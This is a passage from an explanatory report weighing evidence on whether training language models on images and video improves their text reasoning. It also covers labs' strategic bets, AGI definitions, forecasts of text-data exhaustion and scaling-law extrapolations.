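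The researchers conclude that the modalities always help each other somewhat, but that complex images use up so much capacity that the net effect is a loss. The claim about capacity is reasonable. But a blank red square contains no information about the world that would help predict a newspaper article, so the benefit to language doesn't come from visual knowledge. It probably comes from how the additional task affects the training process. Processing more tokens doesn't explain it alone, since the team got consistent results from a baseline that processed the images but gave them no weight in the loss.

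All these effects are small. The team's longer runs reached perplexities of about 16, and a change of 0.075 is about 0.5% of that.

In March, Tong and colleagues had found that video did not harm text. Their network trained on text and video slightly beat the text-only one on held-out web text, although it did slightly worse on Notes, an internal collection of text less like the training data. The two studies used nearly the same network, with about 1.5 billion parameters active per token, but differed in several other ways:

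| | March study | August study |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 520 billion tokens | 50 billion tokens |
| Video | 520 billion tokens | 50 billion tokens |
| Footage | Raw video at one frame a second | Instruction-style clips, eight frames each |
| What the network predicts for images | Velocity | Clean image |
| Effect on web text | Slightly better | Perplexity worse by 0.052 |

Any of these differences, or chance, could have changed the sign of such a small effect. But in each study, adding as much video as text left the modelling of text almost unchanged in a network of this size. That is encouraging for a developer who wants a model to handle video as well, but it doesn't support the idea that video makes a model better with language.

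Tong and colleagues blame captions for most of the harm that images seem to do. Text perplexity was worst when they added captioned web images. Captions are short and formulaic, so training on them shifts the text distribution the network learns away from articles and books. The semantic distance from the web text was 0.196 for original web captions, 0.215 for stock photograph captions and 0.286 for captions written by an AI model. Perplexity tended to be worse with captions further from the web text, particularly on Notes.

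Three sets of captions are not much evidence, but the August study found the same slight loss when it added captioning, and gave the same reason. Captions cannot be the whole explanation, though, because most of the photographs that worsened perplexity in that study had no captions.

Text and images also compete for computation during training. With a given amount of computation, developers can train a large network on less data or a small one on more. When Tong and colleagues estimated the best balance for standard networks, the ideal amount of text grew with computation to the power 0.53, and the ideal amount of image data to the power 0.63. The ideal ratio of image data to text would therefore be 14 times as high for a network of 100 billion parameters as for one of one billion, and 51 times as high for one of a trillion. The trillion-parameter figure is extrapolated from far smaller networks,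 but it suggests that no single training run would suit both modalities.

Mixtures of experts narrowed the gap, with exponents of 0.59 for text and 0.64 for images. But at the largest budget with reported figures, the jointly trained mixture of experts still had a higher perplexity than the text-only one, 12.3 against 12.0. With standard networks, the joint version had the lower perplexity, 13.3 against 13.6.

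### Adding images early or late

Most developers add images to a finished language model. The August team tested the effect of this delay by training networks on one trillion tokens each, starting with a text-only phase of zero to 800 billion tokens. The rest of each run was half text and half image training. Nearly all visual scores fell steadily as the text-only phase got longer, while the benefit to language levelled off after about 600 billion tokens.

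This is weaker evidence for starting early than it looks, because the experiment changed both when image training began and how much of it each network got. A network that received images from the start got 500 billion tokens of image training, while one that first received them after 800 billion tokens got only 100 billion. That difference in amount alone could have lowered the later network's scores.

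The experiment in *Kimi K2.5* avoids this problem. The Kimi Team kept the total amounts of text and image data the same and changed only when the images arrived:

| Images enter | Image share from then on | Visual knowledge | Visual reasoning | Reading text in images | Text knowledge | Text reasoning | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 25.8 | 43.8 | 65.7 | 45.5 | 58.5 | 24.8 |
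| Halfway | 20% | 25.0 | 40.7 | 64.1 | 43.9 | 58.6 | 24.0 |
| After 80% | 50% | 24.2 | 39.0 | 61.5 | 43.1 | 57.8 | 24.0 |

Adding images early in training gave the best scores in every column except text reasoning, where it practically tied with adding them halfway through. Visual reasoning gained the most, scoring nearly five points higher than when images were added latest. The table has no row for a network trained only on text, so it doesn't show whether images improved the text scores or only lowered them less when added early.

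The learning curves support that reading. When images were added late in training, text performance dropped and then gradually recovered. The Kimi Team thinks the sudden change in data disrupted what the network had learned about language. A network that starts on images near the end also has less time to recover.

The August team ran a similar check, training two versions of its 13.5-billion-parameter network on the same number of image tokens. One version received images early, and the other received none for the first 60% of training. The late version averaged 40.7 on visual questions against 41.4 for the early one, but was slightly better at reading text and charts. The penalty for waiting is much smaller than the trillion-token experiment suggests. The late version also did worse on language, at 51.8% against 52.9%, but it had to fit image training equal to half of the whole run into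 the last 40%. That left little or no room for text, so it may have forgotten some of what it had learned.

Forgetting was more obvious when the team trained on text, image understanding and image generation in separate stages. They tried all six orders, including those that began with images, much as infants see before they learn to talk. None did as well on visual tasks as training on all three together. Mixing in 12.5% of data from earlier stages helped a little.

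Moonshot did not fully follow its own finding when it built the released model. It started the joint training of Kimi K2.5 from a nearly finished version of Kimi K2, which had already processed about 15 trillion text tokens. It then trained the model on about 15 trillion mixed tokens, so training on images began roughly halfway through. Moonshot calls the model "native multimodal" in its report, but the training is closer to the middle row of the table than to the top one.

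### Vision laziness

The August team also looked for the effects of late images inside the network. They took five networks, one untrained and four that had processed between 200 and 800 billion tokens of text. They then gave each the same 200 billion tokens of further training, half of it on images. In every network, the feed-forward layers for images started from random numbers, so none had a head start in vision. The team ran the whole experiment twice, once with image generation and once with captioning, and made four measurements:

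- During training, they recorded the size of the numbers coming out of the image feed-forward layers. These outputs were smaller when the network had trained longer on text.
- They measured the vectors for the two special tokens that mark where an image begins and ends. These vectors were shorter, which the researchers take as a sign that the language part of the network had adapted less to images.
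- They measured the output of the image feed-forward layers again while the finished network was generating or captioning a picture, and it was again smaller.
- They calculated how much attention went to image tokens. When the network wrote a caption, the words placed less of their attention on the picture. When it generated an image, the patches placed less attention on one another.

The researchers call this pattern "vision laziness". In their explanation, a network with strong language skills can often guess the right words without the image, so training puts less pressure on it to learn from the image. It comes to rely on its language prior, meaning what text alone makes likely. Asked the colour of a banana in a photograph, such a model might answer yellow even if the banana is green.

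The measurements are consistent with that account but do not prove it. Small numbers can carry as much information as large ones, so the first three measurements are indirect evidence. Attention is more direct evidence, although a network can extract the relevant information from an image with little attention. The experiment also did not show that the drop in these measurements caused the lower visual scores.

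The Kimi Team found a similar problem in Kimi K2.5, a much larger model. Before visual reinforcement learning, the model sometimes ignored images it needed. The team then rewarded correct answers on tasks that the model could not solve without the picture, such as counting objects or reading charts, and its visual scores rose throughout this training. Developers may therefore be able to partly correct this problem later, though the team did not report how much of it remained.

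### How much text reasoning has improved

No experiment described here shows that pretraining on images or video improves text reasoning in general. The best results show gains on a few spatial tasks and no overall loss.

In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026), researchers trained networks of 71 million to 3 billion parameters on 250 billion text tokens plus up to 75 billion tokens of multimodal data. Adding the multimodal data left the average over 16 text benchmarks about the same, but it substantially improved results on MazeNav and SpatialMap, which in this test described mazes and maps only in words.

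The paper attributes the gain to spatial structure learned from images. The captions may also have helped, because they often describe where things are and the text-only networks never received them. A better control would keep the captions and remove the pictures. *More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this by replacing each image with padding that had no content. Real images made the network better at predicting the text that accompanied them, and this advantage grew with computation. They made no material difference to the best achievable loss on plain text or to overall language scores. Spatial reasoning from written descriptions improved as the networks and their training data grew, with or without real images. Wu and colleagues conclude that visual content has benefits beyond visual inputs, but some of the improvement clearly came from larger networks and more training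 data.

Images can also preserve information that developers lose when they convert documents into text. *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence* (2026) compares visual pretraining with pretraining on the parsed text. The visual version gained most on tests full of charts and diagrams, including 5.4 points on ChartQAPro. The researchers attribute this to the figures, equations, tables and layouts that parsing cannot faithfully recover. This is a good reason to train on the original pages, but doing so mainly improves a model's handling of visual material.

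Careless training on images can seriously harm a model's text reasoning. *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video* (2026) fine-tunes Qwen3-1.7B, a small, fully trained language model, on instructions about images. The model's score fell by 23.5 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 17.7 on the harder MATH500. Knowledge and common sense were largely unaffected. Training on raw video before the fine-tuning reduced the losses to 18.6 and 16.5 points, possibly because the network had already adapted to visual tokens. The fine-tuning data contained no text-only examples, which are usually included to prevent this loss.

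Reinforcement learning provides the most encouraging result. The Kimi Team tested its model on text benchmarks before and after the reinforcement learning on visual tasks:

| Text benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 84.7% | 86.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 84.3% | 86.4% |
| LongBench v2 (long documents) | 56.7% | 58.9% |

The Kimi Team suggests that the visual tasks taught the model to extract structured information more reliably. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so its gain amounts to about four more correct answers. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000, so its smaller gain is unlikely to be due to chance. But some of the visual tasks were mathematics and science problems, and practice on those could improve reasoning even without the images. A second run with the same amount of reinforcement learning on text problems would show whether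 the images mattered, but the team does not report one.

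## Why some labs bet on multimodality and others on text

Experiments so far give little reason to expect that training on images or video will make a model reason better in words. Google DeepMind still treats multimodal training as part of the route to AGI, while OpenAI and Anthropic have put text, code and mathematics first.

The text-first labs' models also read images, so the difference is smaller than it sounds. GPT-6 Astra and every current Claude model accept them. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can write an expense report from pictures of receipts, according to Yahoo Finance's *Anthropic cofounder Daniela Amodei says trusted enterprise AI will transcend the hype cycle* (2026). The labs disagree about how much of a model's training should be on images, sound and video, and about whether the model should also produce them.

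### Four arguments for multimodality

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Models improve with more data. Developers have used most of the good text, but far more video remains, and it holds knowledge that nobody wrote down. | Further progress will need video. |
| Grounding | To understand a word, a system must connect it to the thing it describes. Text connects words only to other words. | Understanding requires perception. |
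| Prediction | Predicting how a scene continues requires knowing how objects move, persist and collide. Training rewards accurate prediction. | A model that learns to predict video learns how the world works. |
| Coverage | AGI means matching people across the whole range of cognitive abilities. These include seeing, hearing and acting. | A system that handles only text cannot be AGI. |

These arguments support different amounts of multimodal training. If the data argument is right, a lab should train on as much video as it can. Grounding might take much less, since it requires only some connection between words and perception. The coverage argument has no bearing on how a lab trains its model, because a developer could add vision to a finished language model by attaching an image encoder.

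Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, made the data argument in May 2026 on the podcast Unsupervised Learning, in an episode titled *Gemini Co-Lead on World Models, RL's Next Domains & Continual Learning*. 凤凰网 published a Chinese translation, *对话Gemini负责人* (2026). He thinks language models have to some extent already absorbed what people have written down, while images and video hold a great deal of further knowledge. Google already trains on them and has found some transfer between modalities, but Vinyals was not sure that images and video had yet had their "GPT moment".

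Vinyals described an old dream of the field: training a network on all the world's images and video, without text, until it understands as much as language models learn from language. Such a network might work out the law of gravity from footage alone. But it is hard to link what happens on screen to concepts without words. Developers get around this by pairing footage with labels or descriptions, but most footage has none, so they can use far less of it this way. Vinyals also said he did not know whether learning from video alone was necessary.

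The variety of the video may matter more than the amount. In *Visual General Intelligence* (Kataoka, Fukuhara et al., 2026), Deva Ramanan of Carnegie Mellon University argues that a million copies of one training example are useless, and that large datasets help mainly because they tend to be diverse. Hours of near-identical frames therefore add little. The white paper grew out of a computer vision workshop and presents individual researchers' answers to whether vision could be a path to AGI. Its 21 co-authors include one from OpenAI and one from Google DeepMind.

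Yuki Asano, another co-author, makes the grounding argument. He writes that depth, motion and containment exist before anyone names them, so a system should learn them by watching and connect them to words afterwards. Language would then be a way to question and teach "an already grounded world model". The white paper's introduction adds that advanced eyes appeared roughly half a billion years ago, whereas human language is very recent. But engineers need not follow the order of evolution. A harder question for Asano is how much a model can learn about depth, motion and containment from text, since people have written at length about how things move, break and fit inside one another. Asano also does not endorse today's multimodal models. He doubts that a bigger Transformer would be enough and wants a system that keeps learning as it watches.

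Robert Geirhos of Google DeepMind argues that generating video should teach a model more than labelling pictures does. A network that only has to label photographs can learn to answer "cow" whenever it detects grass. One that generates the scene must also get the cow, the lighting and the shadows right. Google's video model Veo 3 can outline objects and solve simple mazes without training on those tasks. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* and asked whether video models might become general-purpose tools for vision, as language models did for text. Geirhos, who worked on that study, is now convinced that they will. His claim covers only visual tasks, however, and a model could master all of them without being able to prove a theorem.

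Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind and now its chair, told Semafor in May 2026 that "an AGI is going to have to understand the physical world". He could imagine models planning in pictures instead of text, as people do. "We'll see if AIs need to or can get around it," he said, though he thought it "almost certainly going to be needed". *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI for science* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes him describing imagination as "a type of simulation". On that view, a model that can generate video could simulate several actions before choosing one.

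In June an interviewer asked Hassabis whether text-based models such as Anthropic's Mythos could lead to AGI or whether a multimodal approach was needed. He replied that Google DeepMind was working hard on several approaches, including coding, and that a "full AGI system" would also have to understand the physical world, according to the transcript *DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis Says Google's Still Winning AI Talent* (2026). He mentioned robotics and assistants in smart glasses as applications. Both are good reasons to want a model that can see, but neither is evidence that vision would make the model better at other tasks.

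Google also hopes for that wider benefit. According to The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, Koray Kavukcuoglu said that "making a better text-understanding model should inherently help the world-modeling aspect". This is transfer from text to visual data, where the Meta experiments also found the clearest gains. A lab that wanted video to improve its model's reasoning in words would need transfer in the opposite direction.

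### The case for putting text and code first

On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced the end of Sora, its video generator. Six months earlier it had introduced Sora 2 as possibly "the GPT-3.5 moment for video". Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* reports that the app reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, but that downloads had fallen 45% by January. Sora was also using a lot of computing power when every leading lab was short of it. Its closure ended a deal for Disney to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Shortly before the announcement, OpenAI's head of applications had told staff to focus on coding and business products and avoid "side quests", according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Sherwood News' *OpenAI is shipping everything. Anthropic is perfecting one thing*.

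OpenAI closed Sora but kept its research team, which now works on simulating the world for robots. This suggests that the closure had more to do with a costly product and falling demand than with whether video leads to AGI.

Soon afterwards, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Kantrowitz asked Brockman why OpenAI was betting on its GPT models when Sora had been making progress. Brockman said that OpenAI had settled the debate over how far text models could go. He said "it is going to go to AGI" and that the company had "line of sight". He called the Sora models "a different branch of the tech tree" and said OpenAI did not have the computing power to pursue both, so the choice was a matter of "sequencing and timing". When Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by making this choice, Brockman answered "absolutely, yes".

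Brockman's "text models" include spoken conversation and image generation, which he placed on the GPT branch in the same interview. He said OpenAI would keep investing in image generation because it uses the GPT architecture. He was distinguishing GPT models from video models that use diffusion. Other developers have combined next-token prediction and diffusion in one network, as in *Transfusion* and Reka's Rho-1, so the cost of maintaining two branches depends partly on how OpenAI chose to build its systems. Generating video is expensive in any case, and Ramanan attributes Sora's end to that expense.

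Limited computing power explains why a lab must choose, but not why it should choose code and mathematics. The argument for those runs roughly as follows:

1. A program can check many answers in code and mathematics automatically, so models can practise on them at great scale.
2. Models that are good at both can do a growing share of AI research.
3. Faster AI research will help solve the remaining problems, including those in vision and robotics.
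4. A lab with limited computing power should therefore spend it on code and mathematics first.

The first premise holds because reinforcement learning already works this way. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, provides some evidence for the second. Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that the model helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. It was also the first OpenAI model to have other models play a significant role in supervising its training.

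The third premise is the riskiest. Better algorithms might reduce the visual data a model needs, but someone still has to collect or simulate data on how hard to grip an egg. Vinyals said that Google has no data on how an object feels in the hand.

Vinyals also rejected the idea that a lab has to choose between the two bets. When his interviewer suggested that other labs cared more about code and self-improving AI, he answered that the two questions are at different levels, because code is a way models may improve themselves, while multimodality concerns what kind of model is being improved. He said he was working on self-improving AI himself. This is a fair answer from a company with Google's resources, but a lab with limited computing power may still need to decide which comes first.

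The Decoder's *GPT reasoning models have "line of sight" to AGI* contrasts the claim by OpenAI's Brockman with the views of several other researchers. Yann LeCun, who favours world models, holds that language models do not understand the physical world and lack lasting memory. François Chollet defines intelligence as the ability to learn new skills efficiently, and he ranks language models very low by that measure. Training on video might address part of LeCun's objection but would do little about Chollet's. The potential of language models also has defenders outside OpenAI, including Adam Brown of Google DeepMind.

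A model that outputs only text can also do visual work, by writing code that draws or by operating a program that does. In OpenAI's examples, Astra lays out a circuit board, builds a 3D city and animates a car's transmission, all in ordinary design software. Anthropic took a similar approach in October with Claude Motion, which makes animated explainers. According to Anthropic's *Build live dashboards and animate explainers with Claude* (2026), Claude writes code that moves text, charts and images, and the tool uses no video generation model. The result contains "no generated footage and no AI-generated people", and users can edit every word and number or open the animation in other companies' tools, such as Runway. Anthropic presents this as a feature of a product for explaining one's own work, and does not say in the announcement whether AGI needs video. Drawing through code or design software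 suits diagrams and 3D models better than realistic footage of a street.

### Does an AGI have to see and hear?

Brockman ended the press briefing on Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". He said he believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Some definitions exclude Astra because it does not process sound.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that thinks at least as broadly and skillfully as a well-educated adult. It measures this across ten areas based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from about a century of test results. Each area is worth 10 points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI. Vision and hearing are two of the areas, and others include mathematics, reasoning and long-term memory. GPT-4 scored 27 points and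 GPT-5 scored 57.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) gives the weights and scores within each area. Converted to points out of 100, they are:

| Ability | Points available | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Vision: perceiving images and video | 4 | 2 |
| Vision: generating images and video | 3 | 2 |
| Vision: reasoning about what is seen | 2 | 0 |
| Vision: scanning a complex scene | 1 | 0 |
| Hearing: recognising speech | 4 | 4 |
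| Hearing: speaking naturally | 3 | 2 |
| Hearing: telling speech sounds apart | 1 | 0 |
| Hearing: rhythm | 1 | 0 |
| Hearing: judging music | 1 | 0 |

A text-only system cannot reach 100 points, so the coverage argument succeeds under this definition. But most of the sensory points are for perception. Only about seven clearly depend on non-text output, and these are for generating pictures, speaking and, in part, rhythm. The definition therefore gives much more support to models that take in images and sound than to models that also produce them.

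The coverage argument gives labs little reason to train one model jointly on several modalities. GPT-5 earned two of the three points for generating images and video, although OpenAI offered it to developers as a model that outputs only text. The score presumably includes the work of a separate image generator. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, lists tool use among the conditions that AGI tests leave unsettled. If tools count, a lab can satisfy the coverage argument by connecting a language model to specialised models for vision and speech.

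GPT-5's largest weakness was the long-term storage of new memories, where it scored zero, accounting for 10 of the 43 points it was missing. Vision and hearing together accounted for another 10, but they also supplied 10 of the 30 points it gained over GPT-4.

These totals add the areas together, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* also reports geometric means, which are close to zero if any component is. The geometric mean lowers GPT-5's vision score from about 40% to 1.1%. A system with full marks in eight areas and none in vision or hearing would score 80% by the ordinary average and zero by the geometric mean.

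The argument's remaining premise, that general intelligence includes acting, gets little support here. Human ability theory covers more than the ten areas. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 of its broad abilities, including touch, smell and physical movement. Hendrycks and colleagues left out touch and motor skills because they wanted to measure the mind rather than its sensors or actuators. Yet they award points for a natural-sounding voice and for moving a mouse pointer quickly. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that the theory predates the dispute over AI, but that the choice of tests and weights was discretionary.

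A person blind from birth would lose most of the points for vision and fall short of 100, but would still have general intelligence. The definition measures how closely a system matches a typical educated adult's range of abilities, which may be wider than general intelligence requires. OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Under that standard, sight, hearing and movement matter to the extent that such work depends on them.

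In an interview that CMSWire published, Hassabis said that the general part of intelligence is whether a system can learn "across any domain". By that standard, a model that started with only text but quickly learned to use a camera would be more general than one that started with every sense but could learn nothing new.

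## Whether video can supply the data that text no longer can

The data argument for multimodality is that developers are running out of good text and can use video instead. They probably are running short of public text, although when it will run out is uncertain by several years. Video is plentiful, but the evidence that it can replace text is weak, and labs have found other ways to get more training out of the text they have.

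### How much text is left

The best-known forecasts of when text will run out come from the research institute Epoch AI. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. An update with the same title (Villalobos and colleagues, 2024) moved the most likely date to 2028, with an 80% chance that it falls between 2026 and 2032.

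The old forecast was based on a supply of about 10 trillion tokens, roughly half from web pages and half from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages can work better than curated text, which made the estimate five times as large. Researchers also found that a model can train on the same text several times with little loss in performance, which multiplied the estimate by another two to five.

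The revised estimate of Villalobos and colleagues works roughly like this:

1. Google's index holds about 250 billion web pages, with about 7,000 bytes of plain text each, and a token takes about four bytes. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, their median is 510 trillion tokens.
2. Between 10% and 40% of that text is good enough for training, which leaves 51 to 204 trillion tokens.
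3. Repetition makes each token worth three to five, for a total of 153 to 1,020 trillion.

Their central figure is 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

Nobody seems to have improved on that count since. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, gives the same range and warns that training could use the whole stock before 2030. The AI Index Report 2026 still cites the 2026–2032 window, according to Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*. *AI scaling*, a list of Epoch AI's work, has no new estimate among its entries from April to November 2026.

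A rough calculation gives a similar date. The largest known training sets of 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*. At the 2.7-fold yearly growth reported in *AI in 2030*, they would reach 300 trillion in 2027. But Kimi K2.5, released in early 2026, trained on only about 30 trillion tokens, images included, less than half what that trend implies. Labs that keep their totals secret may have used more.

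The date also depends on how developers use their computing power. They often train a smaller model on more text than would be ideal, because a small model is cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that using five times the ideal amount would exhaust the stock by 2027, and using a hundred times would have exhausted it by 2025. Developers could still make progress after that by enlarging models while training them on the same text, which could bring gains equivalent to about a hundredfold increase in computation before levelling off.

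### How much video there is

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the internet held about 10 trillion seconds of video, or some 317,000 years. Data from YouTube make that plausible. Researchers generated random YouTube addresses and counted how many led to a video, and *How big is YouTube?* gives their resulting estimate as 13.3 billion videos. If YouTube held all 10 trillion seconds, the average video would last about 12 minutes. Science World's *Numbers in the News* puts uploads at 500 hours a minute, which adds nearly a trillion seconds a year.

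Converting seconds into tokens is much less certain, because the answer depends on the encoding:

| Tokens per second of video | Where the rate comes from | Total for 10 trillion seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | Epoch AI's central guess | 220 trillion |
| 70 | Lowest Gemma 4 setting, one frame a second | 700 trillion |
| 256 | The March study from Meta and New York University | 2,560 trillion |
| 1,120 | Highest Gemma 4 setting, one frame a second | 11,200 trillion |

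The largest total is 51 times the smallest, although both cover the same footage. Even Epoch AI's figures are inconsistent. Villalobos and colleagues estimated 1,350 trillion tokens of video at roughly 30 tokens a second, which implies about 45 trillion seconds of footage.

Much of this footage would teach a model little. According to The Atlantic's *There Are 14 Billion Videos on YouTube*, hours-long church services, condo-board meetings and miscellaneous clips far outnumber the viral videos. The picture hardly changes during a board meeting, so most of the new information is in what people say. Developers can transcribe the speech, but that yields far fewer tokens. If someone talked at an ordinary pace for all 10 trillion seconds, the transcripts would come to about 33 trillion tokens, roughly a tenth of the estimated stock of text.

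Most footage also has no description of what it shows. Tong and colleagues found that video alone did not teach a network to answer questions about pictures or to draw from a prompt. It also needed captioned images. To get descriptions for video, they had a model caption the change between one short clip and the next and then check its own caption, which produced about 12 million annotated clips. The method could annotate much more video, but a network trained on the captions also learns the captioning model's mistakes.

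Even a large new stock of data would not last long if training sets keep growing at the recent rate of 2.7 times a year. At Epoch AI's guess of 22 tokens for each image or second of video, images and video together add about 400 trillion tokens to the roughly 500 trillion of raw web text. That would delay running out of data by about seven months. Ten times as much image and video data would delay it by a little over two years.

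### What a visual token is worth to a language model

Adding video tokens to text tokens treats the two as interchangeable. Liew and colleagues tested how far this holds for images by fitting a formula in which a token of image-and-text data counts as some fraction of a text token for predicting plain text. The fraction was 0.77 for web pages that mix text with pictures and 0.44 for captioned images. On that basis, 100 billion tokens of captioned images help as much as 44 billion tokens of text, minus a separate penalty because captions differ from ordinary prose. For predicting captions, a text token was worth only 0.013 of a captioned-image token.

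These rates come mainly from a network of 300 million parameters, and the study did not include video. They may also overstate what the pictures contribute. When Wu and colleagues replaced the pictures with empty padding, the text loss barely changed, so most of the benefit probably comes from the words around the pictures. If so, video without words would be worth much less than 0.44 of a text token to a language model.

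*Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* estimates the effect of adding image-and-text data equal to 30% of the text. To reach the same text loss as a text-only network, the mixed network needed about 10% less computation on text but 17% more in total. Multimodal data can therefore reduce the amount of text needed, which might justify the extra computation for a lab that has run out of text, but not for one short of computing power.

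### How much visual data a large model needs

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's error to its size, its data and the computation spent on it. Training a network with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about

$$C=6ND$$

arithmetic operations, so with a fixed budget, a larger network has to train on less data. A budget of $10^{21}$ operations pays for one billion parameters and 167 billion tokens, or for four billion parameters and 42 billion tokens. A network that is too small lacks capacity, and one that is too large gets too little training.

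To find the best size, researchers train networks of several sizes on the same budget and plot the error against the logarithm of the size. The points form a U-shaped curve whose lowest point marks the best size. Repeating this for several budgets shows how the best size and the best amount of data grow:

$$N_{\text{best}}\propto C^{a},\qquad D_{\text{best}}\propto C^{b},\qquad a+b=1.$$

In March 2026 Tong and colleagues did this for dense networks, which have no mixture of experts. For language they found $a=0.47$ and $b=0.53$, so with ten times the budget, the network should be about 3.0 times as large and trained on 3.4 times as much text. For vision they found $a=0.37$ and $b=0.63$, so the network should be about 2.3 times as large and trained on 4.3 times as much image data.

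One network has only one size, so the useful comparison is how much data of each kind suits a network of size $N$. If $N\propto C^a$, then $C\propto N^{1/a}$, and substituting this into the formula for data gives

$$D_{\text{best}}\propto C^{b}\propto N^{b/a}.$$

For language, $b/a$ is 0.53/0.47, or about 1.13. For vision it is 0.63/0.37, or about 1.70. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{D_{\text{vision}}}{D_{\text{language}}}\propto N^{1.70-1.13}=N^{0.57}.$$

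Relative to a one-billion-parameter network, that gives the factors of 14 at 100 billion parameters ($100^{0.57}$) and 51 at a trillion ($1000^{0.57}$). The researchers say meeting the visual requirement at that size would take more data and computation than labs currently use for language pretraining.

If this is right, very large models could use the enormous stock of video. But the error behind the vision figures measures how well the network generates captioned photographs. A lower error means better pictures, but it does not measure performance on text. The researchers also did not fit a separate law for video.

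With a mixture of experts, the exponents became 0.41 and 0.59 for language and 0.36 and 0.64 for vision. By the same calculation, the ratio grows as $N^{0.34}$, where $N$ now counts only the parameters active for each token. The factor falls to about 5 at 100 billion active parameters and about 10 at a trillion. Most of that change comes from language needing more data, since the vision exponents hardly moved. Ten times the compute now requires 3.9 times as much text instead of 3.4. The design therefore makes it easier to train both modalities together, but it could bring on the text shortage sooner.

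### How far to trust the extrapolation

The March study gives scores for training budgets up to $10^{21}$ operations. By the usual rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, that budget suits a language model of about three billion parameters, so the trillion-parameter figure extrapolates the trend to a model more than 300 times larger. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, put the training of recent flagship models such as Kimi K2.5 at about $10^{25}$ operations, ten thousand times the March study's largest budget.

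Small errors in the exponents also change the result a great deal. Moving the language and vision values of $a$ towards each other by 0.02 each cuts the trillion-parameter factor from 51 to about 11, and moving them apart by the same amount raises it to about 280. Errors of that size are realistic, since Wu and colleagues estimated the text exponent from one set of runs in two standard ways and got 0.649 and 0.578.

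Later studies did not find the same gap:

| Study | Network | Text: size / data | Visual: size / data | What the visual error measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues, March | Dense | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.37 / 0.63 | Generating images |
| Tong and colleagues, March | Mixture of experts | 0.41 / 0.59 | 0.36 / 0.64 | Generating images |
| *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, July | Mixture of experts, no encoder | 0.65 / 0.35 | 0.69 / 0.31 to 0.62 / 0.38 | Predicting text that accompanies images |
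| Chen and colleagues, September | Mixture of experts, with encoder | 0.42 / 0.58 | 0.46 / 0.54 | Predicting text that accompanies images |
| Chen and colleagues, September | Mixture of experts, no encoder | 0.43 / 0.57 | 0.57 / 0.43 | Predicting text that accompanies images |

In the September study, data for the visual task needed to grow more slowly than text data, the reverse of the March result. In the July study, which needed to grow faster depended on the mixture, and the difference was small either way. The most likely explanation is that generating images takes much more data than reading them, although the studies also used different data and architectures. A lab whose model only has to read images may therefore never face the 51-fold imbalance, and would have less use for video data.

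### Making more data from the text that remains

Labs that put text first can address the shortage another way, by having models produce training data. This works best where checking an answer is easier than finding it. In programming, for example, a lab can keep the model's solutions that pass a test as new training data, or use the test results for reinforcement learning.

A small amount of human text can yield much more training data. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the reasoning training of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, started from tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and answers. The model generated trillions of tokens while training on them. OpenAI's models were already producing about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, or 37 trillion a year, more than twice the largest known training set of that time. Most of that output would make poor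 training data, but it shows that models can produce enough text.

The capacity to generate such data is also growing quickly. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, faster than the 2.7-fold yearly growth of training sets. Customers use much of that capacity, so the figure is only an upper limit on what labs could devote to training. In more direct evidence from 2026, Kimi K2.5's text scores rose after reinforcement learning on visual tasks.

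In a rough calculation from 2024, Epoch AI estimated that generating good enough synthetic data for a new model would take about as much computation as training it. Relying too heavily on a model's own output may also make its successors worse, a problem known as model collapse. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) adds that synthetic text is less varied than human writing, and that nobody can reliably verify its quality on open-ended subjects. A second model can judge the text, but it may share the first one's errors.

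Synthetic data has therefore eased the shortage most in code and mathematics, which are also the subjects text-first labs care about most. It helps less with facts about the physical world that nobody has written down. A program can check a proof, but checking a description of how wet clay slumps requires a good simulator or a recording of real clay.

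## Whether understanding requires perception

If the grounding argument is right, no amount of text would be enough for understanding, even if better synthetic data could solve the shortage of text.

### Two arguments that text is not enough

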